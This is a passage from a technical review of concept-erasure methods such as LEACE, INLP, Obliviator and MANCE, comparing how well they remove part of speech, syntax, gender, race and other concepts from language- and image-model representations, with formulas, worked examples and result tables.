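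In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the BERT experiment with erasers that remove about one direction per label. The table gives word accuracy as a percentage, which was 94.1% before any edit.

| Eraser | Fine tags erased | Same number of random directions | Coarse tags erased | Same number of random directions |
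|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 14.6 | 4.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| Mean Projection | 65.4 | 93.9 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 71.0 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

INLP had to remove 765 directions to erase the fine tags in this run, up from 585 in the original. Removing that many random directions did even more harm than removing part of speech, so the INLP result is not evidence that BERT uses fine tags. LEACE gives much better evidence and shows a much smaller effect. Erasing coarse tags with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 4 points, compared with 32 in the original experiment.

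The two tag sets also allow a rough test of abstractness in the taxonomic sense. "Noun" is a more general category than "plural noun", and erasing the coarse tags with LEACE did less damage, lowering performance on the model's task by 4 points, compared with 23 for the fine tags. The number of labels probably explains much of the gap, since 45 labels involve more directions than 12. It can't explain all of it, because erasing grammatical relations, which have 41 labels, lowered performance by only 7 points. These drops don't measure leakage. After LEACE, a new linear probe scored 16.3% on fine tags, compared with 13.2% for always guessing the most common tag. This small excess is compatible with the theorem, which concerns loss on the data used to fit the eraser, not accuracy on new words.

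Most of the damage was to function words. With both Mean Projection and LEACE, accuracy on determiners such as "the" dropped by 68 points, while accuracy on verbs did not change. This is likely because a few words make up nearly all determiners, so the average determiner vector nearly identifies the word itself. In closed classes like this, part of speech and word identity are entangled almost by definition. There are thousands of verbs, so the average verb vector does not identify any particular one.

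Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report a single run of each experiment, on one model from 2018. Their random control removes the same number of directions as LEACE but changes the vectors less. In the version with hidden words, the average cosine similarity between original and edited vectors (1 means the same direction) was 0.86 after LEACE erased the fine tags and 0.97 after the random removal. Part of the gap between the LEACE and control results could therefore come from the size of the edit alone.

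To test the effect of erasing part of speech before the last layer, Belrose and colleagues in *LEACE* erased it from one of BERT's twelve layers at a time and ran the remaining layers on the result. Edits before layer 8 had only mild effects, and the largest drop came at layer 11. Linear probes, by contrast, detect part of speech best in earlier layers. BERT may not use the information until late, or later layers may work out the part of speech again from whatever an early edit leaves.

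### Concept scrubbing

To rule out such recovery, *LEACE* introduces concept scrubbing, which erases the concept at every layer. Fitting an eraser for each layer on a single run of the unedited model, then switching them all on together, can fail because an edit at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next. The second layer's eraser would remove the differences between the old class averages, but the new averages might differ along other directions.

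Scrubbing therefore fits the erasers in order:

1. Collect the vectors that enter the first layer, and fit LEACE to them.
2. Apply this eraser, and run the edited vectors through the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the vectors that come out, apply it, and run the next layer.
4. Continue to the last layer.

Each eraser is then fitted to the vectors it will receive. INLP is too destructive for this because its damage adds up across layers until the output is gibberish.

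Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from two families of language models from 2023, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia. For each family, they fitted the erasers on about four million tokens of its training data and tested them on about four million more. Software assigned the part-of-speech tags. The table gives the models' average loss in predicting text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The model names include the number of parameters, in millions (M) or billions (B).

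| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Guessing from token frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
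| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Scrubbing part of speech at every layer more than doubled the loss in every model, while projecting out the same number of random directions barely changed it. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech.

The comparison with SAL makes it uncertain how much the models rely on part of speech. Applied to the same vectors, SAL and LEACE flatten the same directions and differ only in how they change the rest of the vector. Yet SAL raised the loss of LLaMA 7B by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04. The difference must be collateral damage, so using SAL alone would overestimate the role of part of speech. LEACE's figure may also include such damage, because three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a guess from token frequency, and a model that had lost only part of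 speech ought to do better than that.

Unlike SAL's orthogonal projection, LEACE's projection can lengthen a vector. In early experiments, the vectors at some layers grew until the model no longer produced valid numbers. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with just enough SAL to stop the overall variance from growing. The blend still defeats linear probes because both LEACE and SAL do.

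### Scrubbing syntax from a translation model

Part of speech is a broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues wanted to see scrubbing tried on narrower ones. Kumon and Yanaka did this with syntax in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). They trained small networks from scratch, some to translate English into Japanese and others to turn sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table." In one test, such phrases modified indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat."

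The translation model correctly translated 99.9% of sentences of the familiar kind and 47.0% of the new ones. By switching off some of the weights, Kumon and Yanaka found a subnetwork that got 91.4% of the new sentences right. They then erased either phrase boundaries or the grammatical dependencies between words. Erasing phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy on new sentences almost to zero. Erasing only the boundaries connected with modified indirect objects reduced it less, although a model that worked by grammatical rules should have needed them. Kumon and Yanaka conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on syntax and partly on a shortcut.

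To check the eraser, Kumon and Yanaka also trained a linear probe after each scrubbing on the last layer of the encoder, the half of the network that reads the English sentence. In nearly every setting, the probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences, and its best result was 9.7%. This is a lenient test of leakage, because a probe can label most words correctly and still score 0% if it misses one in every sentence. They argue that nonlinear traces must be negligible too. A linear probe can't establish that, but the collapse in the model's accuracy suggests that it made little use of any that remained.

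The test of surgicality was translating content words one by one, which needs no syntax. In the full translation model, accuracy on this task was 90.1% before scrubbing, 88.8% without phrase boundaries and 90.0% without grammatical dependencies. The largest loss in any version was about 7 points. Syntactic features are as abstract as part of speech and depend on more of the sentence, yet LEACE removed them with little harm to word meanings. Results on natural text could well be worse, because the test sentences came from a generator with a small vocabulary and exact grammatical labels.

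### Variants of LEACE

LEACE sees only the representation when it edits. If the true label is also available, an even smaller edit is possible. EleutherAI, the research group where LEACE originated, describes this version as oracle LEACE:

$$x' \;=\; x - \Sigma_{xz}\,\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - E[z]).$$

Here Σzz is the covariance matrix of the label's entries. With two equally common classes, the formula moves each class halfway towards the other. In the worked example, it subtracts z from x₁. The average squared change is 1, compared with 2 for LEACE and 3 for deletion.

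Oracle LEACE's edit can itself reveal the label. Suppose a representation is a single number, 0 or 1, and that it is 1 for three quarters of nouns and one quarter of verbs. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so oracle LEACE lowers every noun by 0.25 and raises every verb by 0.25. Both classes now average 0.5, and linear probes fail. But nouns now take only the values −0.25 and 0.75, and verbs only 0.25 and 1.25. A nonlinear probe can therefore classify every word correctly, although the best possible probe was right only 75% of the time before the edit. In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore recommends the oracle version only for models that undergo no further training. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information about the label, because it never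 uses the label of the word it edits.

Like ordinary LEACE, free-form LEACE, which EleutherAI derived later, needs no labels during editing, but its edits need not have the form Ax + b. It first estimates how probable each label is given the whole vector, then subtracts a multiple of that estimate. If the probabilities are a linear function of the vector, as they are in the worked example, the result is the same as ordinary LEACE. Otherwise the edit can be smaller, but estimating the probabilities is difficult for vectors with hundreds of numbers. The guarantee still covers only linear probes.

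Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that SAL and LEACE lead to identical predictions when a new linear classifier is trained on the edited vectors without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). LEACE's smaller edit therefore gives no advantage in that setting. The worked example shows why: SAL leaves (0, x₂) and LEACE leaves (x₂, x₂), and any weighted sum of either pair is a multiple of x₂. For the same reason, newly trained, unregularised linear probes for control concepts give the same results for both erasers, so they don't show which is more surgical. The choice of eraser matters when the later parts of the model stay fixed, as in amnesic probing and scrubbing.

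For such cases Holstege and colleagues propose SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version of the paper), which protects a chosen task. Let y be the task's label, such as profession, and Σxy its covariance with the representation. SPLINCE is the smallest edit that meets two conditions:

$$A\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad A\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}.$$

LEACE also meets the first condition. The second keeps the task's linear relationship with the vectors unchanged. If Σxy is (0, 1) in the worked example, LEACE would turn it into (1, 1). SPLINCE has to keep it at (0, 1), and the only edit that does so while mapping (1, 0) to zero is to delete x₁, which gives a mean squared change of 3 instead of 2. If Σxz and Σxy point in the same direction, no edit can meet both conditions. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE did less damage to the main task than earlier methods on the biographies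 and other data. They also suggest using it to separate closely related concepts, for example to remove gender bias from a model while keeping its knowledge of grammatical gender.

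## Race and gender under nonlinear probes

Suppose a representation is a single number x, −1 or 1 for people in group A and −3 or 3 for people in group B, with all four values equally common. Both groups average zero, so *LEACE*, which only makes averages equal, leaves every value unchanged. No linear probe can get a lower log loss than a constant guess, though a threshold at 2 can still be more accurate than that guess, as in the earlier four-cluster example. A nonlinear probe that checks whether |x| is greater than 2 separates the groups perfectly.

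A concept can be hidden in real vectors in a similar way, which is why nonlinear probes could still recover gender from word vectors after 35 rounds of INLP. A projection fitted to class averages is not enough to remove this kind of information.

### Matching variances as well as averages

In the example, the groups differ in variance, which is 1 for A and 9 for B. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the LEACE theorem to such differences. A probe that can use squares and products of the numbers in a vector does no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average and the same covariance matrix. Their eraser, quadratic LEACE, makes both equal. For a vector x in class i, with average mᵢ and covariance matrix Σᵢ, the edit is

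$$T_i(x) \;=\; \bar m + \Sigma_i^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_i^{1/2}\,\bar\Sigma\,\Sigma_i^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_i^{-1/2}(x - m_i).$$

Here m̄ is the overall average, and Σ̄ is a shared covariance matrix, chosen so that the vectors move as little as possible. When the vector is a single number, the formula rescales each group so that its standard deviation equals the average across groups. The standard deviations in the example are 1 and 3, so the target is 2. Multiplying group A by 2 and group B by 2/3 turns every value into −2 or 2, and no probe can tell the groups apart.

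Quadratic LEACE needs the concept label of every input, so it can add information about the label, as oracle LEACE can. Suppose two groups, A and B, are equally common. Values in A are 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −1 or 1, while values in B are always −1 or 1. Before the edit, the best possible probe identifies the group correctly 87.5% of the time. The standard deviations are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so quadratic LEACE multiplies A by 1.5 and B by 0.75. The averages and variances now match, but A takes the values 0 and ±1.5 while B takes ±0.75, so a probe can identify the group from any value.

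Quirke and Belrose call this effect backfiring and saw it in image classifiers. They erased class information, such as whether an image shows a ship, from small photographs and trained networks from scratch on the edited images. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly. Two newer designs also struggled at first, but after about 16 passes through the data their loss dropped sharply and ended lower than on unedited images. An approximate version of the eraser, which needs no labels, removes the directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. It cannot backfire in this way, but it leaves some quadratic information behind, and in most cases it slowed learning less than LEACE did. Quirke and Belrose advise caution with all known quadratic erasers, and they did not test any of them on race or gender.

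A nonlinear probe can still tell two groups apart when their means and covariances match. For example, if group A's values are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and group B's are 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2 with equal probability, both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but no value occurs in both.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham used a related edit, which matches averages and covariances, to steer Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available language model, away from toxic text. The edit lowered the accuracy with which new probes detected a prompt's toxicity from 86.8% to 71.3%. But anyone who knew the edit could easily undo it, because it had an exact inverse. Undoing it raised the probes' accuracy to 84.9%.

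### Erasing in a larger feature space

Kernel methods turn nonlinear erasure into linear erasure by adding nonlinear features to each vector. With x² added to the example, group A becomes (±1, 1) and group B becomes (±3, 9). The averages are (0, 1) and (0, 9), so a linear eraser deletes the second entry. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are in this larger space without computing the extra features, so the space can have infinitely many dimensions. Researchers have built kernel versions of R-LACE and SAL this way.

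Deleting x² does not stop a nonlinear probe, however, because the first entry is still ±1 or ±3 and the probe can square it again. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that erasing a concept linearly in the enlarged space protects it only from probes that are linear in that space. A probe that uses another kernel, or any nonlinear combination of the same features, may still recover it. Linear erasure would be enough if the enlarged vectors were approximately Gaussian, because the relevant dependence would then show up in covariances, but there is no general reason to expect them to be Gaussian.

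### Training an eraser

*Shielded Representations* adapted INLP to neural-network probes in a method called iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP). For each vector, IGBP finds the direction in which the probe's score changes fastest and moves the vector along it towards the boundary where the probe is undecided. It then trains a new probe and repeats. Suppose the probe's score is x² − 4, which puts the boundary at −2 and 2. One step moves 1 to 2.5 and 3 to about 2.17. The old probe now assigns both values to group B, but a new probe with a threshold at 2.3 separates the groups again, so one round is not enough. MANCE, covered in the next section, also uses many small steps guided by a nonlinear probe.

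In 2023, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues introduced KRaM, the kernel version of an earlier method called FaRM. KRaM trains a neural network to rewrite the vectors so that members of the same group no longer resemble each other. It uses the rate-distortion function, which estimates how many bits it takes to describe a set of vectors to a given precision. A scattered group takes more bits than a tight cluster, so raising this number for each group breaks up the clusters that a probe could use.

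*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) instead compares the groups' entire distributions. Its method, LEOPARD, trains an orthogonal projection to minimize the maximum mean discrepancy between groups. This measure compares how similar vectors are within groups with how similar they are across groups, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer erases more of the concept but also more of the other information. Training may still leave small differences between the groups' averages, so a two-stage version removes these differences with a linear eraser before training the projection.

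LEOPARD has far fewer parameters to train than KRaM, but its projection can only remove whole directions from the representation. In the one-number example, the projection would have to delete the number entirely, while a nonlinear edit could keep its sign.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, directly reduces the statistical dependence between the edited vector and the concept. It measures this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which adds up the squared strengths of correlations between functions of the vector and functions of the label. In the example, x² is a function of the vector that correlates with the group. For n inputs, the estimate is

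$$\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}} \;=\; \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{trace}(KHLH).$$

The matrix K contains the kernel similarity of every pair of edited vectors, L contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts averages. The result is large if inputs with the same label tend to have similar vectors. With a suitable kernel, the true value, which this formula estimates, is zero only if the vector and the label are independent, so that no probe can use the vector to predict the label.

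Obliviator applies the kernel to the edited vectors, so it would notice if a probe could recover the group by squaring x again. The price is that no closed formula gives the best edit. Obliviator therefore works in rounds of two steps:

1. Train a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while raising the HSIC between its output and the information worth keeping. That information comes from the original vectors, the vectors from the previous round and, if they are available, the labels of a task such as predicting professions.
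2. Find nonlinear functions of the output that correlate as strongly as possible with the information worth keeping and have no correlation with the concept. Their values become the vectors for the next round.

Akbari and colleagues found that task labels matter most in the late rounds, when what remains of the concept is most entangled with the task. Without these labels, a weak signal such as whether a tweet mentions someone can get lost among everything else the original vectors encode.

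### An autoencoder that receives the concept separately

The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, from October 2026, also uses HSIC to remove the concept, but preserves other information differently. An encoder e turns each vector x into a code of 512 numbers. A decoder d then has to rebuild x from the code and the concept label c. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j - d(e(x_j), c_j)\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\widehat{\mathrm{HSIC}}(e(x), c).$$

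The decoder receives the label separately, so the code does not need to contain it but must contain everything else about x. In the example, the encoder can output just the sign of x, and the decoder can return −3 when given "negative" and "group B". After training, the code replaces the original vector, and the encoder needs neither the concept label nor any task labels to compute it.

Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no other deterministic, independent code can contain more information about the original vector x. They assume that each vector is determined by the concept and some remaining content, that both can be recovered from the vector, and that the content is independent of the concept. Biographies violate the last assumption if the content includes profession, which is correlated with gender. The theorem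 also describes an ideal result, which training may not reach.

An experiment on artificial data tested what happens when the assumption fails. The data had three content variables, one of which was gradually tied to the concept. Leakage stayed at chance throughout. As the tie grew stronger, the code lost more information about the tied variable, but it kept most of that information when the tie was weak or moderate. It kept the other two variables almost intact throughout.

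### Results on tweets and biographies

The race experiments use DIAL, two data sets drawn from a collection of tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. The task in DIAL-Sentiment is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the task in DIAL-Mention is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. As in the INLP experiment on tweets, dialect stands in for race. The labels distinguish African-American English from Standard American English, so the erasers remove a way of writing. If abstractness is measured by distance from surface wording, this target is less abstract than an author's race would be in general.

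The table gives the accuracies of nonlinear probes in percent. No eraser changed the language model itself. Always guessing the more common label gives an accuracy of 53.7% for gender in *Bias in Bios*, 50.1% for race in DIAL-Mention and 63.1% for race in DIAL-Sentiment.

| Data and concept | Model | Eraser | Uses task labels | Leakage | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bias in Bios*, gender | BERT | None | – | over 99 | 80.5 |
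| | BERT | Obliviator | no | about 56 | about 56 |
| | BERT | Obliviator | yes | about 56 | about 61 |
| | BERT | Autoencoder | no | about 56 | about 74 |
| | GPT-2 | Obliviator | both versions | about 58 | 56–65 |
| | GPT-2 | Autoencoder | no | about 58 | about 70 |
| | DeepSeek 7B | None | – | over 99 | 84.8 |
| | DeepSeek 7B | Obliviator | both versions | about 57 | 50–70 |
| | DeepSeek 7B | Autoencoder | no | about 57 | 76.3 |
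| | Llama 3.2 1B | None | – | over 99 | 83.4 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | Obliviator | both versions | about 63 | 66–74 |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | no | about 63 | about 81 |
| DIAL-Mention, race | BERT | Autoencoder | no | 53–57 | 69–71 |
| DIAL-Sentiment, race | BERT | Autoencoder | no | 62–64 | 62–67 |

The ranges for the tweets cover three kinds of probe: a four-layer neural network, a kernel classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier. No single kind always detected the most leakage. In DIAL-Mention, the neural network predicted race at almost chance level, while the nearest-neighbour classifier was about seven points above chance. Using only one kind of nonlinear probe can therefore underestimate leakage.

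On the biographies, the autoencoder kept more information about profession than Obliviator at the same level of gender leakage, even when Obliviator had the profession labels. KRaM, LEOPARD and the other methods either left much more gender information or removed more information about profession. Akbari and colleagues had found a similar gap. In their tests without task labels or fine-tuning, the most thorough of the earlier methods left probes 12 points above chance on DIAL-Mention, 9 on DIAL-Sentiment and 8 on *Bias in Bios*, while Obliviator brought them close to chance on all three.

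The autoencoder's inventors reported the table's figures for Obliviator. For each method, they reported the best of five training runs, so typical results are probably worse. All four models date from before 2025, and the largest has only seven billion parameters.

Even the autoencoder's codes are not fully independent of race. Simai and colleagues tested this statistically on separate samples of held-out tweets. The test never detected a dependence with 1,000 tweets per sample, but with 5,000 it detected one in 13 of 20 samples from DIAL-Mention and 10 of 20 from DIAL-Sentiment. A probe with enough data might be able to use some of the faint traces that remain.

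Neither race nor gender was consistently harder to erase in these results. With the same model, eraser and three kinds of probe, leakage was 1 to 3 points above chance for gender in the biographies, 3 to 7 for race in DIAL-Mention and at most 1 for race in DIAL-Sentiment. Leakage differed more between the two race data sets than between either of them and the biographies, so the data set seems to matter at least as much as the concept.

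The effect of erasure also depends on the model. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator, when given task labels, could remove gender from DeepSeek's vectors with only a mild loss of profession accuracy, while the same erasure reduced accuracy more with BERT. They conclude that the loss reflects associations a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link. The autoencoder's results support this less clearly. Profession accuracy fell about 8 points with DeepSeek and 6 with BERT, although DeepSeek started higher and remained slightly higher after erasure.

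### The least that perfect erasure can cost

Some loss is unavoidable with any eraser. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues studied how much information about the original vector X can remain in an edited vector Z that reveals nothing about the concept A. The eraser sees only X, so once X is known, A says nothing further about Z. The information that Z carries about X is therefore the same as the information it carries about X and A together, which splits into two parts:

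$$I(Z;X) \;=\; I(Z;A) + I(Z;X \mid A).$$

Perfect erasure makes the first part zero. The second can't exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known. So

$$I(Z;X) \;\le\; H(X \mid A).$$

In the opening example, X has four equally likely values, which is two bits of information. Knowing the group leaves two values, or one bit. A perfect eraser can therefore keep at most one bit, and keeping the sign of x reaches that limit.

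The paper assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, that there are more vectors than groups, and that no vector occurs in more than one group. Under these conditions perfect erasure is always possible, though sometimes only by discarding nearly everything. An eraser can reach the bound if the groups have the same set of probabilities, assigned to different vectors. It then pairs each vector in one group with an equally probable vector in the other and gives both the same output. If the probabilities don't match, the paper's method has to choose some outputs at random, and in a synthetic test it kept less information than the bound allows.

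On synthetic data with equal distributions, the method reached the bound. INLP and LEACE kept a lot of information but left the concept detectable, while FaRM and KRaM erased the concept but lost much of the other information. Real vectors are harder because the method must estimate their distribution, in up to 3,072 dimensions, from a limited sample. Even so, the method left less gender information in word vectors, and less information about religion in vectors for online comments, than the methods it was compared with. It did not retain clearly more of the original vectors than the nonlinear methods did.

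The bound measures how many bits remain, not whether they are useful. An eraser could map −1 and 3 to one output and 1 and −3 to another. Its output would still contain one bit about x and none about the group, but it would no longer reveal the sign. The autoencoder's guarantee also allows this, since a decoder that is given the group can still recover x. To prove that their decoder can convert a vector from one group to the other without changing its content, Simai and colleagues must also assume that the content has no symmetries of this kind.

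The same reasoning limits how much information can remain about a task that is correlated with the concept. If Y is a person's profession, Z can contain at most H(Y | A) bits about it. Suppose half the people are women and half are men, three quarters of the women are nurses, and three quarters of the men are surgeons. Profession has one bit of entropy, but at most 0.81 bits can remain after gender is erased. A classifier that uses the edited vectors must also label the same share of women and men as nurses. Whatever that share is, the classifier will mislabel at least a quarter of the people, even if the original vectors revealed every profession.

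In this bound, the minimum loss from perfectly erasing a concept depends only on how strongly the concept is correlated with the information one wants to keep. If that minimum is higher for abstract concepts, they must be correlated with more of that information. Practical erasers can lose more than the minimum, and abstractness might affect that extra loss.

### Features that are hidden, not deleted

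A low score for a concept in a model's output is weaker evidence of erasure than a probe's failure to find the concept. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, showed this in a tiny network that compresses 16 artificial features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They placed two features, A and B, in opposite directions along one line and trained the network to stop outputting B. At first they let only the output stage change.

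Detection was measured as the chance that an input with B scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After suppression, the average over 100 networks was 0.505. Restoring only the constant added to B's score before the output raised it to 0.815. B still increased the score, but training had pushed the score below zero, and the network outputs zero for any negative score. The recovery was incomplete, since the repaired output detected only 35.5% of the inputs that contained B at a threshold that gave about 1% false alarms.

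In a set of 30 such networks, LEACE, which edits the four numbers themselves, reduced detection of B to 0.502. It also more than doubled the error in reconstructing A, because the two features lie on the same line. Suppressing B at the output left B in the four numbers but did not affect A. By the usual measure of surgicality, suppression therefore looked like the better method.

The features are artificial, so these numbers do not transfer to race or gender. The simple repair also does not always work. In networks with an extra layer, restoring the constant raised detection only from 0.509 to 0.538. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train as fast as the output stage, the repair failed completely, and detection by a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible probes could still detect some of B.

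## Forty facial attributes and three text concepts under one protocol

Most comparisons so far involve different data sets, erasers and probes, so a difference in results between two concepts could come from any of these. Avitan and colleagues reduced this problem by running the same erasers under the same rules in 119 settings, each combining a model, a target concept and one or more control concepts. They also introduced their own eraser, MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure).

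### Edits that stay near natural representations

A model computes a vector of several thousand numbers for each input, and the vectors for real inputs seem to fill only a small part of the space of possible vectors. Avitan and colleagues treat this part as a manifold, a possibly curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like the two-dimensional surface of a globe in three-dimensional space. Their manifold constraint hypothesis is that if two edits remove the target concept equally well, the one that stays on the manifold will do less damage to other concepts.

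Research on steering, which edits representations to change a model's output, gives the idea some outside support. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved representations from one weekday to another in questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Moving them along a fitted manifold kept the outputs closer to natural ones than moving them in a straight line did. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions followed a bell curve. Straight-line steering widened the curve as it shifted the centre, while steering along the manifold roughly preserved its shape. *Why Steering Works* (2026) builds a similar assumption into a formula for how a model's abilities decline as steering pushes representations off the manifold. These results make it plausible that leaving the manifold is harmful, but they concern a model's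 outputs, not whether probes can still find other concepts after an erasure.

### One round of MANCE

MANCE makes many small edits. In each round it does the following for every representation x:

1. Take a neural-network probe that predicts the target concept, and compute its gradient at x, the direction in which its score rises fastest. Scale the gradient to length one and call it u.
2. Find the unedited representations nearest to x. These come from natural inputs, so they show how natural representations vary in that area.
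3. Subtract the neighbours' average and apply singular value decomposition. This gives perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, along which the neighbours spread out, and a singular value σ for each that measures how far they spread. The leading r directions approximate the manifold near x, as a flat map approximates a small part of the globe.
4. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along these directions, and give more weight to directions with more spread:

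$$d \;=\; \sum_{j=1}^{r} \sigma_j\,(v_j\cdot u)\,v_j, \qquad t = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

5. Move x along t, but only a short way:

$$x' \;=\; x - \lambda\,(x\cdot t)\,t, \qquad \lambda = \min\!\Big(\lambda_{\max},\ \frac{\varepsilon R}{|x\cdot t|}\Big).$$

R is the average distance from x to its neighbours. The choice of λ ensures that one round moves x by at most εR. Every experiment used ε = 0.1, so x moved by at most a tenth of R per round. The fixed limit λ_max rarely mattered.

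Suppose x = (3, 2, 1), its neighbours vary only in their first two numbers, twice as much in the first as in the second, and the probe's gradient is u = (0.48, 0.64, 0.6). MANCE sets the gradient's third number to zero, because the neighbours do not vary in it, and doubles the first relative to the second. This gives (0.96, 0.64, 0), or t ≈ (0.83, 0.55, 0) after scaling. If R is 2, the vector may move 0.2 units and ends up at about (2.83, 1.89, 1). An unconstrained edit would also have changed the third number of x.

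MANCE runs for 60 rounds, with a new probe every eighth round. Two variants apply simpler erasure methods first. MANCE+ starts with LEACE, and MANCE++ adds a step that deletes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. LEACE has no effect in the earlier example, with one group at −1 and 1 and the other at −3 and 3, but this extra step would delete the number.

MANCE took about eight minutes in a test where LEACE took under four seconds, and editing a new vector also requires a search for its neighbours. Unlike Obliviator, MANCE always returns vectors of the original length, so they can go back into the model.

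### The common rules

The text experiments used 13 openly available language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. Avitan and colleagues took representations from the middle layer of each model and erased three concepts:

- **Gender** in the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with profession as the control.
- **Sycophancy**, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, with answer preference as the control.
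- **Safety** of a response, with its helpfulness as the control.

That makes 39 settings. The other 80 used CLIP, a 2021 image model trained to match pictures with captions, and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes. Avitan and colleagues erased each attribute in turn and measured the damage to five others, once using the five most correlated with the target and once using the five least correlated.

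Leakage is the accuracy of a newly trained two-layer neural probe minus that of the best constant guess. To compare erasers fairly, Avitan and colleagues set a limit on how far control accuracy could fall, such as 1 or 5 percentage points. For each eraser, they reported the round with the least leakage among those within the limit. If no round met the limit, they left the setting out of that eraser's average, so a low average can mean that an eraser succeeded only in the easy settings.

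### Results for the three text concepts

The table gives average leakage in percentage points, then how many of the settings within the limit are at chance, meaning within half a point of the constant guess. IGBP is the method from *Shielded Representations* that repeatedly moves vectors to a neural probe's decision boundary. AmbCE++ is MANCE++ without the manifold constraint.

| Eraser | Leakage, 1-point limit | At chance | Leakage, 5-point limit | At chance |
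|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 | 13.7 | 8 of 39 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 | 9.4 | 4 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| AmbCE++ | 5.7 | 7 of 20 | 10.0 | 11 of 32 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13 of 35 | 1.8 | 24 of 39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23 of 38 | 0.7 | 29 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 | 0.0 | 34 of 38 |

MANCE also reduced the leakage that other erasers left behind. With a 1-point limit, it cut leakage from 15.2 points to 1.8 when run after INLP and from 11.5 to 1.6 when run after IGBP. At this limit, MANCE+ did slightly better than MANCE++, whose extra step sometimes reached the limit before the rounds began.

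The count of settings at chance understates how well Obliviator erased the safety concept. On several models, its probe scored 0.7 or 0.8 points below the constant guess. These settings don't count as "at chance", but a score below the constant guess is no sign of leakage, and a gap that small is within sampling error for 2,400 test examples. Obliviator did fall behind on gender. It reached chance on none of the 13 models with a 5-point limit, while MANCE++ did so on 12. On the Llama and Mistral models, Obliviator left the probe 15 to 25 points above chance.

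Average results for each concept, with a 5-point limit for MANCE++, show which step was responsible for the erasure. Every column except the last gives the probe's accuracy in percent.

| Concept | Constant guess | After LEACE | After LEACE and the covariance step | After MANCE++ | Change in control accuracy with MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0 | 69.3 | 56.3 | 56.0 | −0.4 |
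| Gender | 53.9 | 74.3 | 68.7 | 53.9 | −1.4 |
| Safety | 51.0 | 73.2 | 62.5 | 51.2 | 0.0 |

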